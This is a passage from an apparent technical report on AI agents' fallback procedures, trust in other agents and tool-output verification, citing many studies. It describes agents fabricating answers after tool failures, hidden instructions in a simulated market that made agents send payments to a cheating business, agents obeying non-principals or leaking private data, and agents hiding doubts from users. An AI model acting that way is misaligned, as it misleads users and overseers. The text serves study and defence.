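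Language-model agents have the same weakness. Kraishan (2026) found in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* that they respond much more to error messages than to the content of a result, and that telling them to check each result didn't improve detection. In tests for *PlanBench-XL* (2026), agents never used an error message as an input to a later tool call, but they did use plausible wrong values. An agent that discovers a silent failure late therefore has to find and redo everything it built on the wrong value.

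A fallback for silent failures has to start from a check, such as a second query that counts the invoices. The response to a failed check also matters. When Dip and colleagues only warned agents that a value was suspect, 70.1 per cent of the answers were still wrong. Allowing the answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2 per cent. When the code that runs the tool calls withheld the value, only 1.7 per cent were wrong. Withholding the value stops the agent from using it, though it doesn't recover the right one. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* reports that adding one sentence to the prompt, naming a failure state the agent could report, cut dishonest answers about tenfold. An agent seems much more likely to admit failure if its instructions include a lesser goal that it may settle for.

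Automatic checks will still miss some failures. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) followed a personal-assistant system protected by 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automatic checks. Over eight weeks, people looking at the output caught about 70 per cent of the silent failures, and most of the incidents set off no automatic alarm.

### A fallback procedure for the sales report

A designer can combine these ideas by giving the sales agent three goals, in order of preference. The first is an approved report with the exact figure before the deadline. The second is an approved report that gives a range and names what is missing. The third is a message telling the manager that there is no reliable figure yet, and why. The table lists the assumptions most likely to fail.

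| Assumption | How the agent notices a failure | What it can still deliver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The database is running | An error or a timeout | The exact figure, if the database returns in time |
| It returns every matching invoice | A separate count doesn't match the rows received | The exact figure, after fetching the invoices in smaller batches |
| It applies the date filter | The counts inside and outside the quarter don't add up to the total | The exact figure, after sorting the invoices by date itself |
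| The sub-agent reads all 40 contracts | Its summary must list every contract by number, and some are missing | A range, or the exact figure if there is time to read the rest |
| It invents no rebates | The clause it quotes for a rebate isn't in the contract | The exact figure, after another reading of the disputed contracts |
| It takes instructions only from the agent | It attempts something outside its task | A range, or the exact figure if a new sub-agent can redo all its work safely |
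| The manager replies in time | No reply by a set hour | The same report, approved by a deputy |

Most of these checks cost a few cents, so the agent can run them every time. It should pay for a more expensive one, such as the paralegal's review, only when the break-even rule justifies the cost. No check in the table would catch a manager who approves a figure she knows is too high, so addressing that risk requires a second approver or a change to her bonus.

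Suppose the sub-agent has read only 34 of the 40 contracts and found rebates of €425,000. With invoices of €12 million, sales are at most €11.575 million, because the other six contracts can only lower the figure. If company policy limits rebates to €20,000 per contract, sales are at least €11.455 million. That range may be enough for the board, and it is more useful than a late report or a wrong number stated with confidence.

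The agent can assume that everything works while it runs queries, collects a sub-agent's summary and drafts the report, because it can redo or correct each of these later. It can't undo a decision the board makes based on the report, so it must not release the report until the counts match, every contract is accounted for or listed as missing, and somebody has approved the final version. If a check fails after approval, the agent has to withdraw the draft and ask for approval again.

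The agent also needs to know how long to wait. Suppose it sends the draft at 10:00, the manager normally replies within two hours, a deputy would need three hours, and the deadline is 17:00. Like the robot at the lift, the agent should give the manager until noon and must turn to the deputy by 14:00. Unlike the robot's designers, the company can estimate how often the manager replies after noon and use that estimate to choose a time between noon and 14:00.

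Retries also need a limit. In 22.2 per cent of trials in the worst case Kraishan measured, agents responded to a fault by calling the same tool at least three times in a row. The sales agent might retry a query twice and then move to its next goal.

The agent should stop and report to the manager when there is no longer time to produce even a range, when a second assumption fails before it has recovered from the first (if the designer planned for only one failure at a time), or when it can't explain what it is seeing, for instance because repeating the same count gives a different result each time. The message should state which check failed, what the agent asked for and received, and which figures depend on the result. It should also arrive early enough for the manager to act on it. If she would need two hours to get the figures another way, the agent has to report by 15:00, even if it is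 still trying to fix the problem.

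## Setting and revising trust in other AI agents

Suppose the sub-agent that skipped six contracts is available again for next quarter's report. The sales agent has to decide how much that failure should lower its trust. It also needed a starting level of trust, before the sub-agent had a track record. Companies that build language models have published the starting level they want their models to use.

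### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes principals (Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the users) from everyone else. Other companies' agents are normally non-principals. Claude should be courteous to them if they are courteous in return, but it doesn't have to follow their instructions, and it may become suspicious "if it becomes clear they are being adversarial".

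These roles depend on a party's place in the conversation, not on whether it is a person or a machine. When Claude directs sub-agents, it is their principal, so they take instructions from it. Claude treats anything they send back as information, even if it is worded as a command.

Anthropic asks Claude to trust some sources of information more than others. Claude can trust a well-established programming tool "unless there's clear evidence it is faulty", but should be sceptical of unreliable websites. Some other defaults depend on which mistake would be worse. Claude should be wary of requests for looser behaviour that supposedly come from Anthropic but arrive without proof. It can comply with equally unproven requests for more caution, because it would do that for any user.

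OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, ranked instructions by their source in its October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's own rules came first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Tool results and quoted text had "No Authority", so the model was supposed to ignore any instructions in them unless someone higher in the ranking had delegated authority to them. An agent's reply that arrives as a tool result falls under this rule.

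OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an exception added in the same version. A model may sometimes treat a relevant tool result as having "implicit authority" if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. For example, if the sales agent reads in the company's reporting handbook that figures should be rounded to the nearest thousand, it can reasonably round them.

Anthropic describes an agent that is courteous to other agents at first and becomes more guarded if they behave badly. OpenAI started an outside agent's authority at zero and let a principal raise it. It also asked the model to judge how trustworthy a tool and any "counterparty involved" were before calling the tool. OpenAI said more than Anthropic about delegation. A model needed explicit authorisation to create sub-agents, and had to make sure that they and any sub-agents they created kept to the same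 limits and obeyed requests to stop.

OpenAI has since revised the text, reorganising its guidance around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) also mentions an updated chain of command. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the new one "philosophically and practically similar" to the old.

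Both companies' rules are mainly about whom a model should obey. If an outsider's hidden text leads the sub-agent to write "now email the customer list to this address", the sales agent should refuse under either company's rules. But if the sub-agent reports rebates of €425,000 when the true figure is €500,000, there is no instruction to refuse, so the sales agent needs an estimate of how often the sub-agent is right.

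### Counting successes and failures

Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a success rate θ with a *Beta distribution*, whose density is proportional to

θ^(a−1) · (1 − θ)^(b−1)

Its mean is a / (a + b), and one can think of a and b as numbers of past successes and failures, some of them imaginary. If the counterpart then succeeds s times and fails f times, the probability of that record for a given θ is proportional to θ^s · (1 − θ)^f. Multiplying the two expressions gives another Beta distribution, with a + s in place of a and b + f in place of b. The agent therefore only has to keep two running totals, and its estimate of the counterpart's reliability is

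(a + s) / (a + b + s + f)

Suppose the sales agent starts with a record of 8 successes and 2 failures for the sub-agent, which gives an estimated success rate of 80 per cent. If the sub-agent then gets three summaries wrong, the estimate falls to 8/13, or about 62 per cent.

In the earlier example, the paralegal's check was worth paying for if more than 2.8 per cent of summaries were wrong, and above about 29 per cent it was better to replace the summary without checking. The sales agent starts with an estimate of 20 per cent, so it should check. One failure raises the estimate to 27 per cent, and the agent should still check. A second raises it to 33 per cent, and the agent should stop using the sub-agent's summaries. After that, the agent would need to give the sub-agent an occasional trial job to find out whether it had improved.

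Gaining trust takes much longer. Starting from 8 and 2, the sub-agent would need 63 correct summaries in a row before the sales agent could stop checking. If the next summary were wrong, the sub-agent would need another 35 correct ones.

The starting totals affect both where the estimate begins and how quickly it moves. An agent that starts with 80 successes and 20 failures also begins at 80 per cent, but three more failures lower the estimate only to 78 per cent. Totals that large are reasonable if they come from the same sub-agent doing the same work. For an unfamiliar agent, the totals should be small because they can only come from experience with other agents.

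### Old evidence and serious failures

The formula gives last year's results the same weight as this morning's, and typing errors the same weight as fabrications. Designers often adjust the weights for age, severity or both. The table shows the estimate after three failures in a row.

| How the agent counts | Successes and failures | Estimated reliability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every result counts once | 8 and 5 | 62% |
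| Both totals shrink by 10 per cent before each new result | 5.8 and 4.2 | 58% |
| Each new failure counts three times | 8 and 11 | 42% |

Shrinking the totals gives old evidence less weight. If they shrink by 10 per cent each time, their sum settles at 10, so the agent in effect remembers about ten jobs. This makes little difference in the table, where the agent started with only ten jobs' worth of evidence, but it matters a lot when the record is long. Suppose a sub-agent gets 190 of its first 200 summaries right and then starts getting half of them wrong. Twenty summaries later, an agent that counts all evidence equally still puts the sub-agent's reliability at 91 per cent, while one that discounts old evidence puts it at about 55 per cent.

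The drawback is that the estimate also moves when a counterpart's reliability hasn't changed. If a sub-agent that is 95 per cent reliable fails once, the discounted estimate falls from 95 to 85.5 per cent. How much to discount therefore depends on how often counterparts change.

An agent that counts each failure three times will overestimate how often a sub-agent fails, putting a 5 per cent failure rate at 14 per cent. A failure does more harm than a success does good, but the rule for deciding when to run checks already accounts for that harm, so the extra weight would count it twice.

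A better reason to give failures some extra weight is that unnoticed failures get counted as successes. If the paralegal catches four out of five errors and finds four wrong summaries in a hundred, there were probably five. The agent should then count 95 successes and five failures.

Some failures are also evidence that the counterpart is of a different kind altogether. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that an outsider controls the sub-agent. A sound sub-agent attempts something outside its task once in 10,000 jobs, and a hijacked one does so half the time. If the sales agent sees one such attempt, the probability that the sub-agent is hijacked is

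0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 98 per cent

In a running total, this would have counted as one more failure, so an agent should keep a separate list of events that end its trust immediately.

### When a good record misleads

The Beta calculation assumes that the next job is like the earlier ones. This assumption fails most easily when the earlier jobs were simpler. Suppose a sub-agent gets 98 per cent of standard contracts right and 60 per cent of complicated ones. If nine in ten of its past contracts were standard, its record will be about 94 per cent. If half the contracts in the next batch are complicated, it will get only 79 per cent right. Keeping separate totals for each type of contract solves this, although each total is then based on less evidence.

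The counterpart may also have changed. A company can replace the language model behind an agent without changing the agent's name. If the sales agent knows about the change, it can keep its estimate but give the past record less weight. For example, it could scale a record of 95 successes and 5 failures down to 9.5 and 0.5. Three failures by the new version would then lower the estimate from 95 to 73 per cent, compared with 92 per cent if the sales agent had kept the full record. Johanson and colleagues' poker results suggest that a minor update needn't ruin a cautious strategy, but an agent can't always tell whether an update is minor.

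The hardest case is an agent that behaves well only while the stakes are low. Another company's agent may complete a thousand €100 jobs honestly because its owner wants more business, then cheat on a job worth €50,000. Its record is accurate but covers only jobs too small to be worth cheating on. Neither observing more jobs of that size nor discounting old evidence would show how it will behave on a large one.

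### Picking the reliable peer

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, tested whether language models use such records. In their experiments, a model is given the answers of several other models, its peers, before it answers a question. It is also given each peer's answers to questions in earlier rounds, usually five. They define this history as including the questions and answers but not which answers were right, so the model has to judge that too.

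In one experiment, researchers tested two small models with two peers, one always right and the other always wrong. After training the models to use the peers' track records, they swapped the peers' roles, so that the one with the perfect record gave a wrong answer and the other gave the right one. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse. When the peers showed their reasoning, accuracy changed by between −5.4 and +2.7 percentage points, so the models were mostly ignoring the records and judging the current answers.

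The models judged their peers' answers poorly when none was correct. When both peers were wrong and gave only their final answers, one model's accuracy on maths problems fell to 5.4 per cent. The same model, trained to work alone, had solved 64.9 per cent.

Zhou and colleagues address this problem by splitting the work into two steps. In the first, the model gets only the history and writes a short profile of each peer. In the second, it gets the profiles, the new question and the new answers, but not the history. Because the model writes the profiles before it gets the new answers, a persuasive answer can't influence them. In the version shown below, the model also had to name the most reliable peer at the end of the first step.

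The main tests used four peers. In the hostile version, one peer gave correct answers and the other three argued for wrong ones, using reasoning with small planted errors. The table gives accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, when the model saw only the peers' final answers to the current question.

| Model | Alone | With peers, no history | With peers and profiles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
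| Qwen 3-4B | 55.0% | 47.5% | 67.5% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 52.5% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen 3-30B | 72.5% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.5% | 87.5% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.5% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.0% | 87.5% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.0% | 90.0% | 100.0% |

Profiles helped seven of the eight models. The test had only 40 questions, so each was worth 2.5 points and the smaller differences mean little. When all the peers were trying to answer correctly, the strongest models gained less and sometimes did worse. Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 92.5 to 85.0 per cent, perhaps because the best peer in that version was another copy of Gemini 3 Flash and could add little to what it already knew.

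Zhou and colleagues then repeated the swap with models that used profiles. This time Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40 per cent. The method had made the model rely on the record, so it followed a peer that had been reliable but no longer was. The researchers warn that agents could rely too much on peers that later fail or come under someone else's control, and they leave changes in reliability to future work.

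The peers were also unusually easy to tell apart. If one peer is always right and another always wrong, a single round is enough to distinguish them. If one is right 95 per cent of the time and the other 90 per cent, five rounds provide very little evidence. The better peer gets all five right 77 per cent of the time and the worse one 59 per cent. If a peer is equally likely to be either and gets all five right, the chance that it is the better one rises only from 50 to 57 per cent.

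### Dealing with strangers

An agent that buys from an unfamiliar business has no record by which to judge it. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies this situation in a simulated market. Each customer has an agent that knows which dishes and amenities the customer wants, such as tacos and outdoor seating. Each restaurant has an agent that can answer questions and make offers. The customer's agent searches for restaurants, exchanges messages with some of them and pays for one offer. A second version has building contractors instead of restaurants. The larger markets have 100 customers and 300 businesses.

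When the search gave the buying agents the three best-matching businesses, two of the models came very close to the best possible result. But every model strongly favoured whichever offer arrived first. Agents accepted the first offer between 60 and 100 per cent of the time and almost never accepted the third. According to Bansal and colleagues, this gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. The bias was mildest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, but even then it accepted the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent, a 4.5-fold advantage.

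Like Simon's house seller, these agents seem to take the first acceptable offer. That is sensible when further offers are slow or expensive to get, but here the agent only had to read two more messages. If prices for the same meal are spread evenly between €8 and €16, then on average the first offer will cost €12 and the cheapest of three will cost €10. A restaurant that knows about this habit can also exploit it by answering instantly and charging more.

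When the number of businesses in the search results rose from three to a hundred, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, by 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could choose from.

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses cheat, using invented awards, fake reviews, scare stories about competitors, or hidden instructions to the buying agent. GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable, and hidden instructions often led them to send every payment to the cheating business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, but it was also one of the two models that, in some conditions, accepted the first offer every time, so an agent that is good at spotting lies may still not compare offers.

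These are 2025 models, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. The market also kept no record of past conduct, so whether a business cheated or was honest did not affect how many customers it got later.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes researchers' interactions with agents that had email accounts, long-term memory and the ability to run commands on a computer. Some of the agents followed instructions from people who weren't their owners, and some gave away private information. The study describes individual cases and doesn't estimate how often they occur, but it shows that a developer's written default, such as not taking orders from non-principals, doesn't guarantee how an agent will act.

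### Trust inside a team

Agents that work together every day may each assume that a colleague has done the checking. Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why a team of agents can behave less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Team members ran fewer checks than a lone agent and were more likely to ignore problems they found or pass them on.

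A team can tolerate a small drop in each agent's diligence, but a large drop can cancel the benefit of having more agents. Suppose a lone agent checks a figure 90 per cent of the time, while each of three agents in a team checks it 40 per cent of the time. If the three check independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent. In the sales report, the sub-agent may expect the sales agent to catch any errors, the sales agent may expect the manager to catch them, and the manager may assume that two agents have already checked.

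Srinivasan and colleagues tried group chats and had agents criticise one another's work, but neither reliably solved this problem. Putting a particular agent in charge of safety did work, as did having the coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the team. This is plausibly because both make it clear whose job a check is, whereas a group chat gives every agent another reason to think that somebody else will speak up. For the sales report, this means naming the agent that must compare the invoice counts and requiring it to record the result.

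### Good faith or verification by default

Trusting other agents by default saves the effort and delay of checking them, but verification limits the losses from careless ones. The better default depends on the mix of agents that an agent expects to meet.

Suppose nine in ten unfamiliar sub-agents are careful and get 1 per cent of summaries wrong, while the tenth is careless and gets 20 per cent wrong. The sales agent can't tell them apart in advance. The table gives the expected cost of 100 summaries from one sub-agent, at the same prices as before. Under the last policy, the paralegal checks the first ten summaries, and the sales agent has her keep checking only if she finds an error.

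| Policy | Careful sub-agent | Careless sub-agent | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never check | €10,000 | €200,000 | €29,000 |
| Always check | €22,800 | €76,000 | €28,100 |
| Check the first ten, then decide | €12,200 | €95,500 | €20,500 |

The two fixed policies cost almost the same on average, and checking the first ten summaries costs over a quarter less than either. After ten summaries with no error found, the chance that the next is wrong is about 1.4 per cent, well below the threshold for checking. The agent that started with 8 successes and 2 failures needed 63 correct summaries to get below that threshold. Ten are enough here because the agent assumes there are two distinct kinds of sub-agent, and a careless one would probably have made a visible mistake by then. If most sub-agents fell between the two, the agent would need a longer trial.

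A trial period protects the agent from carelessness but not from strategy, because a dishonest counterpart can behave well for ten jobs. The sales agent then has to continue with random checks, and the right number depends on what the counterpart could gain. Suppose cheating on a job earns the counterpart G if nobody notices. If the agent catches it, the counterpart earns nothing from the job and loses future business worth F. The agent checks a share q of jobs, and a check detects cheating with probability d. Cheating doesn't pay if

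q > G / (d · (G + F))

Suppose a counterpart stands to lose future business worth €5,000 if caught cheating, and a check catches cheating four times in five. The agent then has to check 11 per cent of jobs to deter cheating that would earn €500, 62.5 per cent if it would earn €5,000, and every job if it would earn €20,000. Above €20,000, cheating is profitable even if the agent checks every job, so the agent should split the job into smaller parts or give it to a counterpart with more to lose.

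A trial period also doesn't help with a step the agent can't undo, such as sending out customers' bank details. Verification by default fails when the check depends on the agent being checked, for instance if the sales agent only asks the sub-agent whether it read all 40 contracts.

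## Testing whether an agent trusts its tools too much

Asking the sales agent whether it verifies its tools' results is no better than asking the sub-agent whether it read all 40 contracts. A designer learns more by giving the agent a false result and seeing whether it reaches the report. A good test of this kind has four steps:

1. Ask the agent each question several times without the tool, and record which ones it gets right.
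2. Give it the tool with correct results, and record its accuracy.
3. Give it the tool again, but change the part of the result that bears on the answer and leave the rest alone.
4. Take the runs in which the false content reached the agent, and count how often it appears in the final answer.

Yang and colleagues call the share in the last step the *adoption rate*. The *override rate* is the same share, counted only over questions the agent can answer without the tool. In their main tests, that means getting at least two of three attempts right.

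Suppose an agent can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions on its own. When a tool gives it a false result for every question, it repeats the error on 70 of them, including 30 of the 60 it could have answered. Its adoption rate is 70 per cent (70 of 100) and its override rate is 50 per cent (30 of 60). The agent gave up a right answer for a wrong one on those 30 questions, while on the 40 it couldn't answer, it had nothing better to go on.

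The second step is needed because an agent that ignored its tools would score zero on both rates. Yang and colleagues shifted a Qwen model's internal activations towards the pattern they show when a code result is corrupted. At the strongest setting, the share of false results the model adopted fell from 58 to 3 per cent, but its accuracy with correct results also fell, from 100 to 10 per cent.

Agents can also neglect a good result without any such interference. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) studied agents that run a geochemistry simulator that produces very long reports. When the output was presented in one particular way, the agents computed the right value about as often as before but gave it as their answer less often, because some relied on a second file instead of the report. Telling them that the report was authoritative solved the problem.

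A test of whether an agent trusts its tools too much has to deliver the false result through the tool. When Yang and colleagues presented a false calculation as something the user had said, six models adopted it 1.8 per cent of the time on average, compared with 40.2 per cent when it came from the code tool. The difference was much smaller for search results and summaries.

An agent that adopts an error may have disregarded evidence against it, or may never have looked for any. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. In one of its cases, a tool reports that it has changed a flight reservation when it hasn't. The agent could discover this by reading the reservation again, but it may do so before it tells the customer, afterwards or never. Among 44 runs in which an agent adopted an error and also saw evidence against it at some point, the evidence came before the agent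 first used the information in only 17, and too late in the other 27. Agents that see the evidence in time but still adopt the error need to weigh evidence better, while those that see it too late need to check sooner.

### Fourteen models and three tools

Yang and colleagues tested 14 models. For web search, they used 418 factual questions and had another model rewrite the search results so that a wrong answer fitted in naturally. For a question about the German chancellor, the wrong answer was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. For the sub-agent, the models asked for summaries of papers and novels and received summaries with one false main claim. For the code tool, the models solved arithmetic problems, and the numbers their code printed came back at anywhere from half to twice their true size. Half of the numbers also had the wrong sign.

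| Tool | Right without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

No model consistently rejected false results from all three tools. Gemini 3.7 Flash adopted only 8 per cent of the false code results, but 41 per cent of the false search results and 36 per cent of the false summaries. GPT-5.4 nano solved 94 per cent of the arithmetic problems on its own, but when the tool returned a wrong answer, it repeated that answer for 60 per cent of the problems it could solve. All 14 models answered correctly that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but after reading false search results several of them named Albert II.

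The agents did use some judgement. They adopted 56 per cent of the false code results that had the right sign, but 15 per cent of those that had the wrong sign. They were also much less likely to accept a search result that answered a different question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, though they still accepted 12.6 per cent of these.

Errors did more damage in tasks where agents depended more on their tools. Seven models answered multiple-choice questions about long documents using a sub-agent's reading report. When the report supported a wrong option, the models chose that option 94.7 per cent of the time. In tasks that combined a lookup with a calculation, accuracy fell from above 98 per cent to between 20 and 26 per cent when both tools returned errors.

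Yang and colleagues also put 90 of the search questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These models adopted 49 to 59 per cent of the false answers, and their override rates were 33 to 40 per cent. The override rates are based on few questions, so Sonnet 5's true rate, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 55 per cent. Stronger models have also come out since.

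### Doubts that don't reach the user

Agents often seem to notice that something is wrong. Nearly every model that Yang and colleagues tested made more tool calls when the code tool returned false numbers. The researchers could read the full reasoning of two Qwen models. In the code runs where these models adopted the false number, they had first mentioned a conflict in 88 and 96 per cent of cases, and had written down the right number in 73 and 64 per cent.

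Across search and code, the models warned the user in only 4.2 per cent of the answers that contained an error adopted from a tool, and one model, Muse Glimmer, gave two-thirds of those warnings.

Kraishan measured whether agents noticed a problem separately from what they did next. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials when the tool returned an error message, and in 58.8 per cent when it returned a plausible wrong value. The second figure is weaker evidence of detection than it appears, because agents also reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of control trials, which had no injected fault.

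*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that a small Qwen model was more likely to fail when it used more words of doubt after its first search. An evaluator who counts expressions of doubt as scepticism will therefore overrate an agent, and should look at the final answer instead.

### Partial data and refused access

Some tasks need data that a model can't already know, such as a company's sales. The evaluator can't measure an override rate on these tasks and has to compare the agent's answer with the truth. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford did this with 30 tasks that used real files, databases and a local web server. They injected nine kinds of fault, for a total of 2,100 runs across four agents. Another model then graded each final answer as correct, false or an honest failure, meaning that the agent said it couldn't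 get the data or gave no result.

| Agent | False answer | Honest failure | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

Haiku succeeded nearly as often as DeepSeek but gave more than three times as many false answers. Success rates alone would have made the two look almost equally safe.

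The kind of fault affected the rate of false answers more than the choice of model did. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3 per cent of runs ended in a false answer. When the operating system refused access to a file, 15.3 per cent of runs ended in a false answer, and in 78.1 per cent the agent failed honestly. One agent that received partial data reported a total revenue of $32,000, the sum of half the rows, when the correct figure was $48,750. The sales agent makes the same mistake when it adds up 1,000 of 1,200 invoices. The 38.3 per cent figure is probably too low, because the partial-data fault left the data unchanged in 84 of the 307 runs in which it occurred.

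Kaynar and colleagues kept the point of failure fixed and varied only what the tool returned, which confirmed that the content of the reply affected how often agents gave false answers. Agents gave a false answer in 35.2 per cent of runs with partial data, 19.8 per cent with an empty result and 16.0 per cent with a refusal. A tool provider can therefore prevent some false answers by having the tool return an error instead of partial data.

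They also made the agents act without writing out their reasoning first. The share of correct answers hardly changed, but false answers rose from 17.3 to 25.6 per cent. In Kraishan's results, reasoning models noticed 9.3 percentage points fewer problems than ordinary versions of the same models, which seems to point the other way. But the reasoning models changed their plans 10.4 points more often after a fault, and recovered about equally often. Reasoning may affect how an agent responds to a bad result more than whether the agent mentions it.

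### When a tool is worse than none

These tests measure the harm from a bad result, but not whether the agent would have done better with no tool. Zhang and colleagues add that comparison. They give their agent the same prompt, actions and number of steps in three conditions. Its searches return correct pages in the first, misleading pages in the second, and no evidence in the third, where the agent has to rely on what it knows.

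The table gives their scores out of 100. For questions that require several facts, the score measures how closely the answer's wording matches the correct answer's. For the other tasks, it is the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and task | Correct results | No results | Misleading results | Break-even share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multi-fact questions | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 56% |
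| GPT-4o, multi-fact questions | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, checking claims | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths with a calculator | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 45% |

In every row, a misleading tool was worse than none. The last column, which follows from the other three, shows how often that would have to happen before the agent should give up the tool. Let C, N and M be the scores with correct, no and misleading results. If a share w of runs is misleading, the average score with the tool is (1 − w)·C + w·M. This equals N when

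w = (C − N) / (C − M)

GPT-4o has a lower break-even share than Qwen on the same questions because it can answer more of them without searching, so it gains less from a search tool. As models get better at answering unaided, a search tool has to be more reliable to be worth using. But a break-even share of 21 per cent is still a far higher failure rate than most companies would accept from a tool, so the result doesn't justify giving up tools in general.

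The harm also depends on the tool continuing to return bad results. When only the first search returned bad results and later ones returned correct pages, Qwen scored 39.1 on the multi-fact questions, not far below the 44.8 it scored with correct results throughout. Replacing the irrelevant pages with wrong ones on related topics only raised its score from 4.7 to 9.5, so obviously irrelevant results don't explain the effect.

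### Whether stronger models defer more

Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, studied a tool that is itself a trained model. Their agent sorted scientific papers into 40 subject areas and could consult a graph neural network, a classifier that uses the citations between papers. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the agent's answer matched the classifier's 97.6 to 99.2 per cent of the time. The agent could also request a score meant to warn it when the classifier was likely to be wrong, but in 83 per cent of cases it made one call to get the label and never asked for the score.

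A model with 1.5 billion parameters agreed with the classifier 60 per cent of the time, one with 3 billion agreed 97 per cent of the time, and one with 7 billion agreed 98 per cent of the time. Wang and Vemuri conclude that stronger models defer more. The evidence for this is thin, because it comes from one family of small models and almost all of the increase occurs between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Two models of about 7 billion parameters from other families, Mistral and OLMo 2, agreed with the classifier only 53 and 60 per cent of the time, which made them less accurate than the classifier.

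Deferring was usually sensible in this task. In all three groups of papers that Wang and Vemuri examined, the classifier was more accurate than the 7-billion-parameter agent working alone. In the group where neighbouring papers mostly shared a subject, the classifier was right 71 per cent of the time, the agent alone 42 per cent, and an agent that looked up the neighbours' subjects 81 per cent. Wang and Vemuri count the lookup as an alternative that the deferring agent passed over, but that agent didn't have the lookup tool.

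Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models tended to adopt fewer plausible errors. Their results include five pairs of models, each pair from the same family but different in size. Across three tools, the larger model adopted fewer of these errors in 13 of 15 comparisons.

The two findings can both be true. A very small model may handle tools too clumsily to follow them, so at first, more capable models agree with their tools more. After that, a larger model knows more and has better grounds for rejecting a false result. But an evaluator shouldn't assume that a bigger model is safe. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), which injected everyday problems such as outages and malformed outputs, concludes that making a model larger doesn't make it more tolerant of faults. In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, Haiku gave about as many false answers as Llama 3.1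 70B, although Haiku got nearly twice as many tasks right.

### Prompts, labels and training

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction. Yang and colleagues tried three, each with six models. The first was to compare the tool's result with what the model already knew, the second was to check again in a different way if the two conflicted, and the third was to report any conflict to the user. The table shows average adoption rates, with accuracy on correct search results as the control.

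| Instruction | Search | Sub-agent | Code | Accuracy with correct search results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% | 94.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% | 90.9% |
| Check again | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% | 94.2% |
| Report conflicts | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% | 93.3% |

Telling models to compare reduced adoption of false results most for search and summaries, but it also made some models doubt correct results. Qwen3-30B's accuracy with correct search results fell from 91 to 72 per cent. Yang and colleagues therefore prefer telling models to check again, which barely reduced accuracy. The effect of this instruction varies by model and tool. For GPT-5.4 nano, it cut adoption of false code results from 60 to 31 per cent but had no effect on adoption of false search results. Kraishan's prompt to check each result may have failed because it didn't tell agents what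 to do about a conflict.

Labelling search results by reliability had less effect. When the researchers marked the false results as having low reliability and told the models to consider the label, the models still adopted 70.3 per cent of them, compared with 74.9 per cent when they were marked as highly reliable. Without that instruction, the labels made no significant difference.

Further training also helped little. The most consistent method showed models pairs of responses to the same false result and taught them to prefer the one that resisted it. This lowered adoption in all three models tested, but by no more than 4.7 percentage points. Training GPT-OSS-20B on examples of successful runs raised adoption by about 10 points, even when some of the examples showed a model resisting a false result. The training sets contained only a few hundred examples, so larger ones might help more.

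The models' internal activations seem to contain information that training could use. A simple classifier that read these activations could distinguish false code results from correct ones almost perfectly, even though it was tested only on runs in which the model had accepted the result.

### Adding a monitor

Kaynar and colleagues added a second, stronger model to monitor the agent. After an error message appears, this monitor reviews every later step and can tell the agent to change its approach. Before the agent submits its answer, ordinary code checks whether the main figures appear in the tools' outputs, or recalculates a total from the rows that the agent retrieved. If the check fails, the agent gets one chance to revise. The monitor then checks some of the remaining answers to see whether they address the right question.

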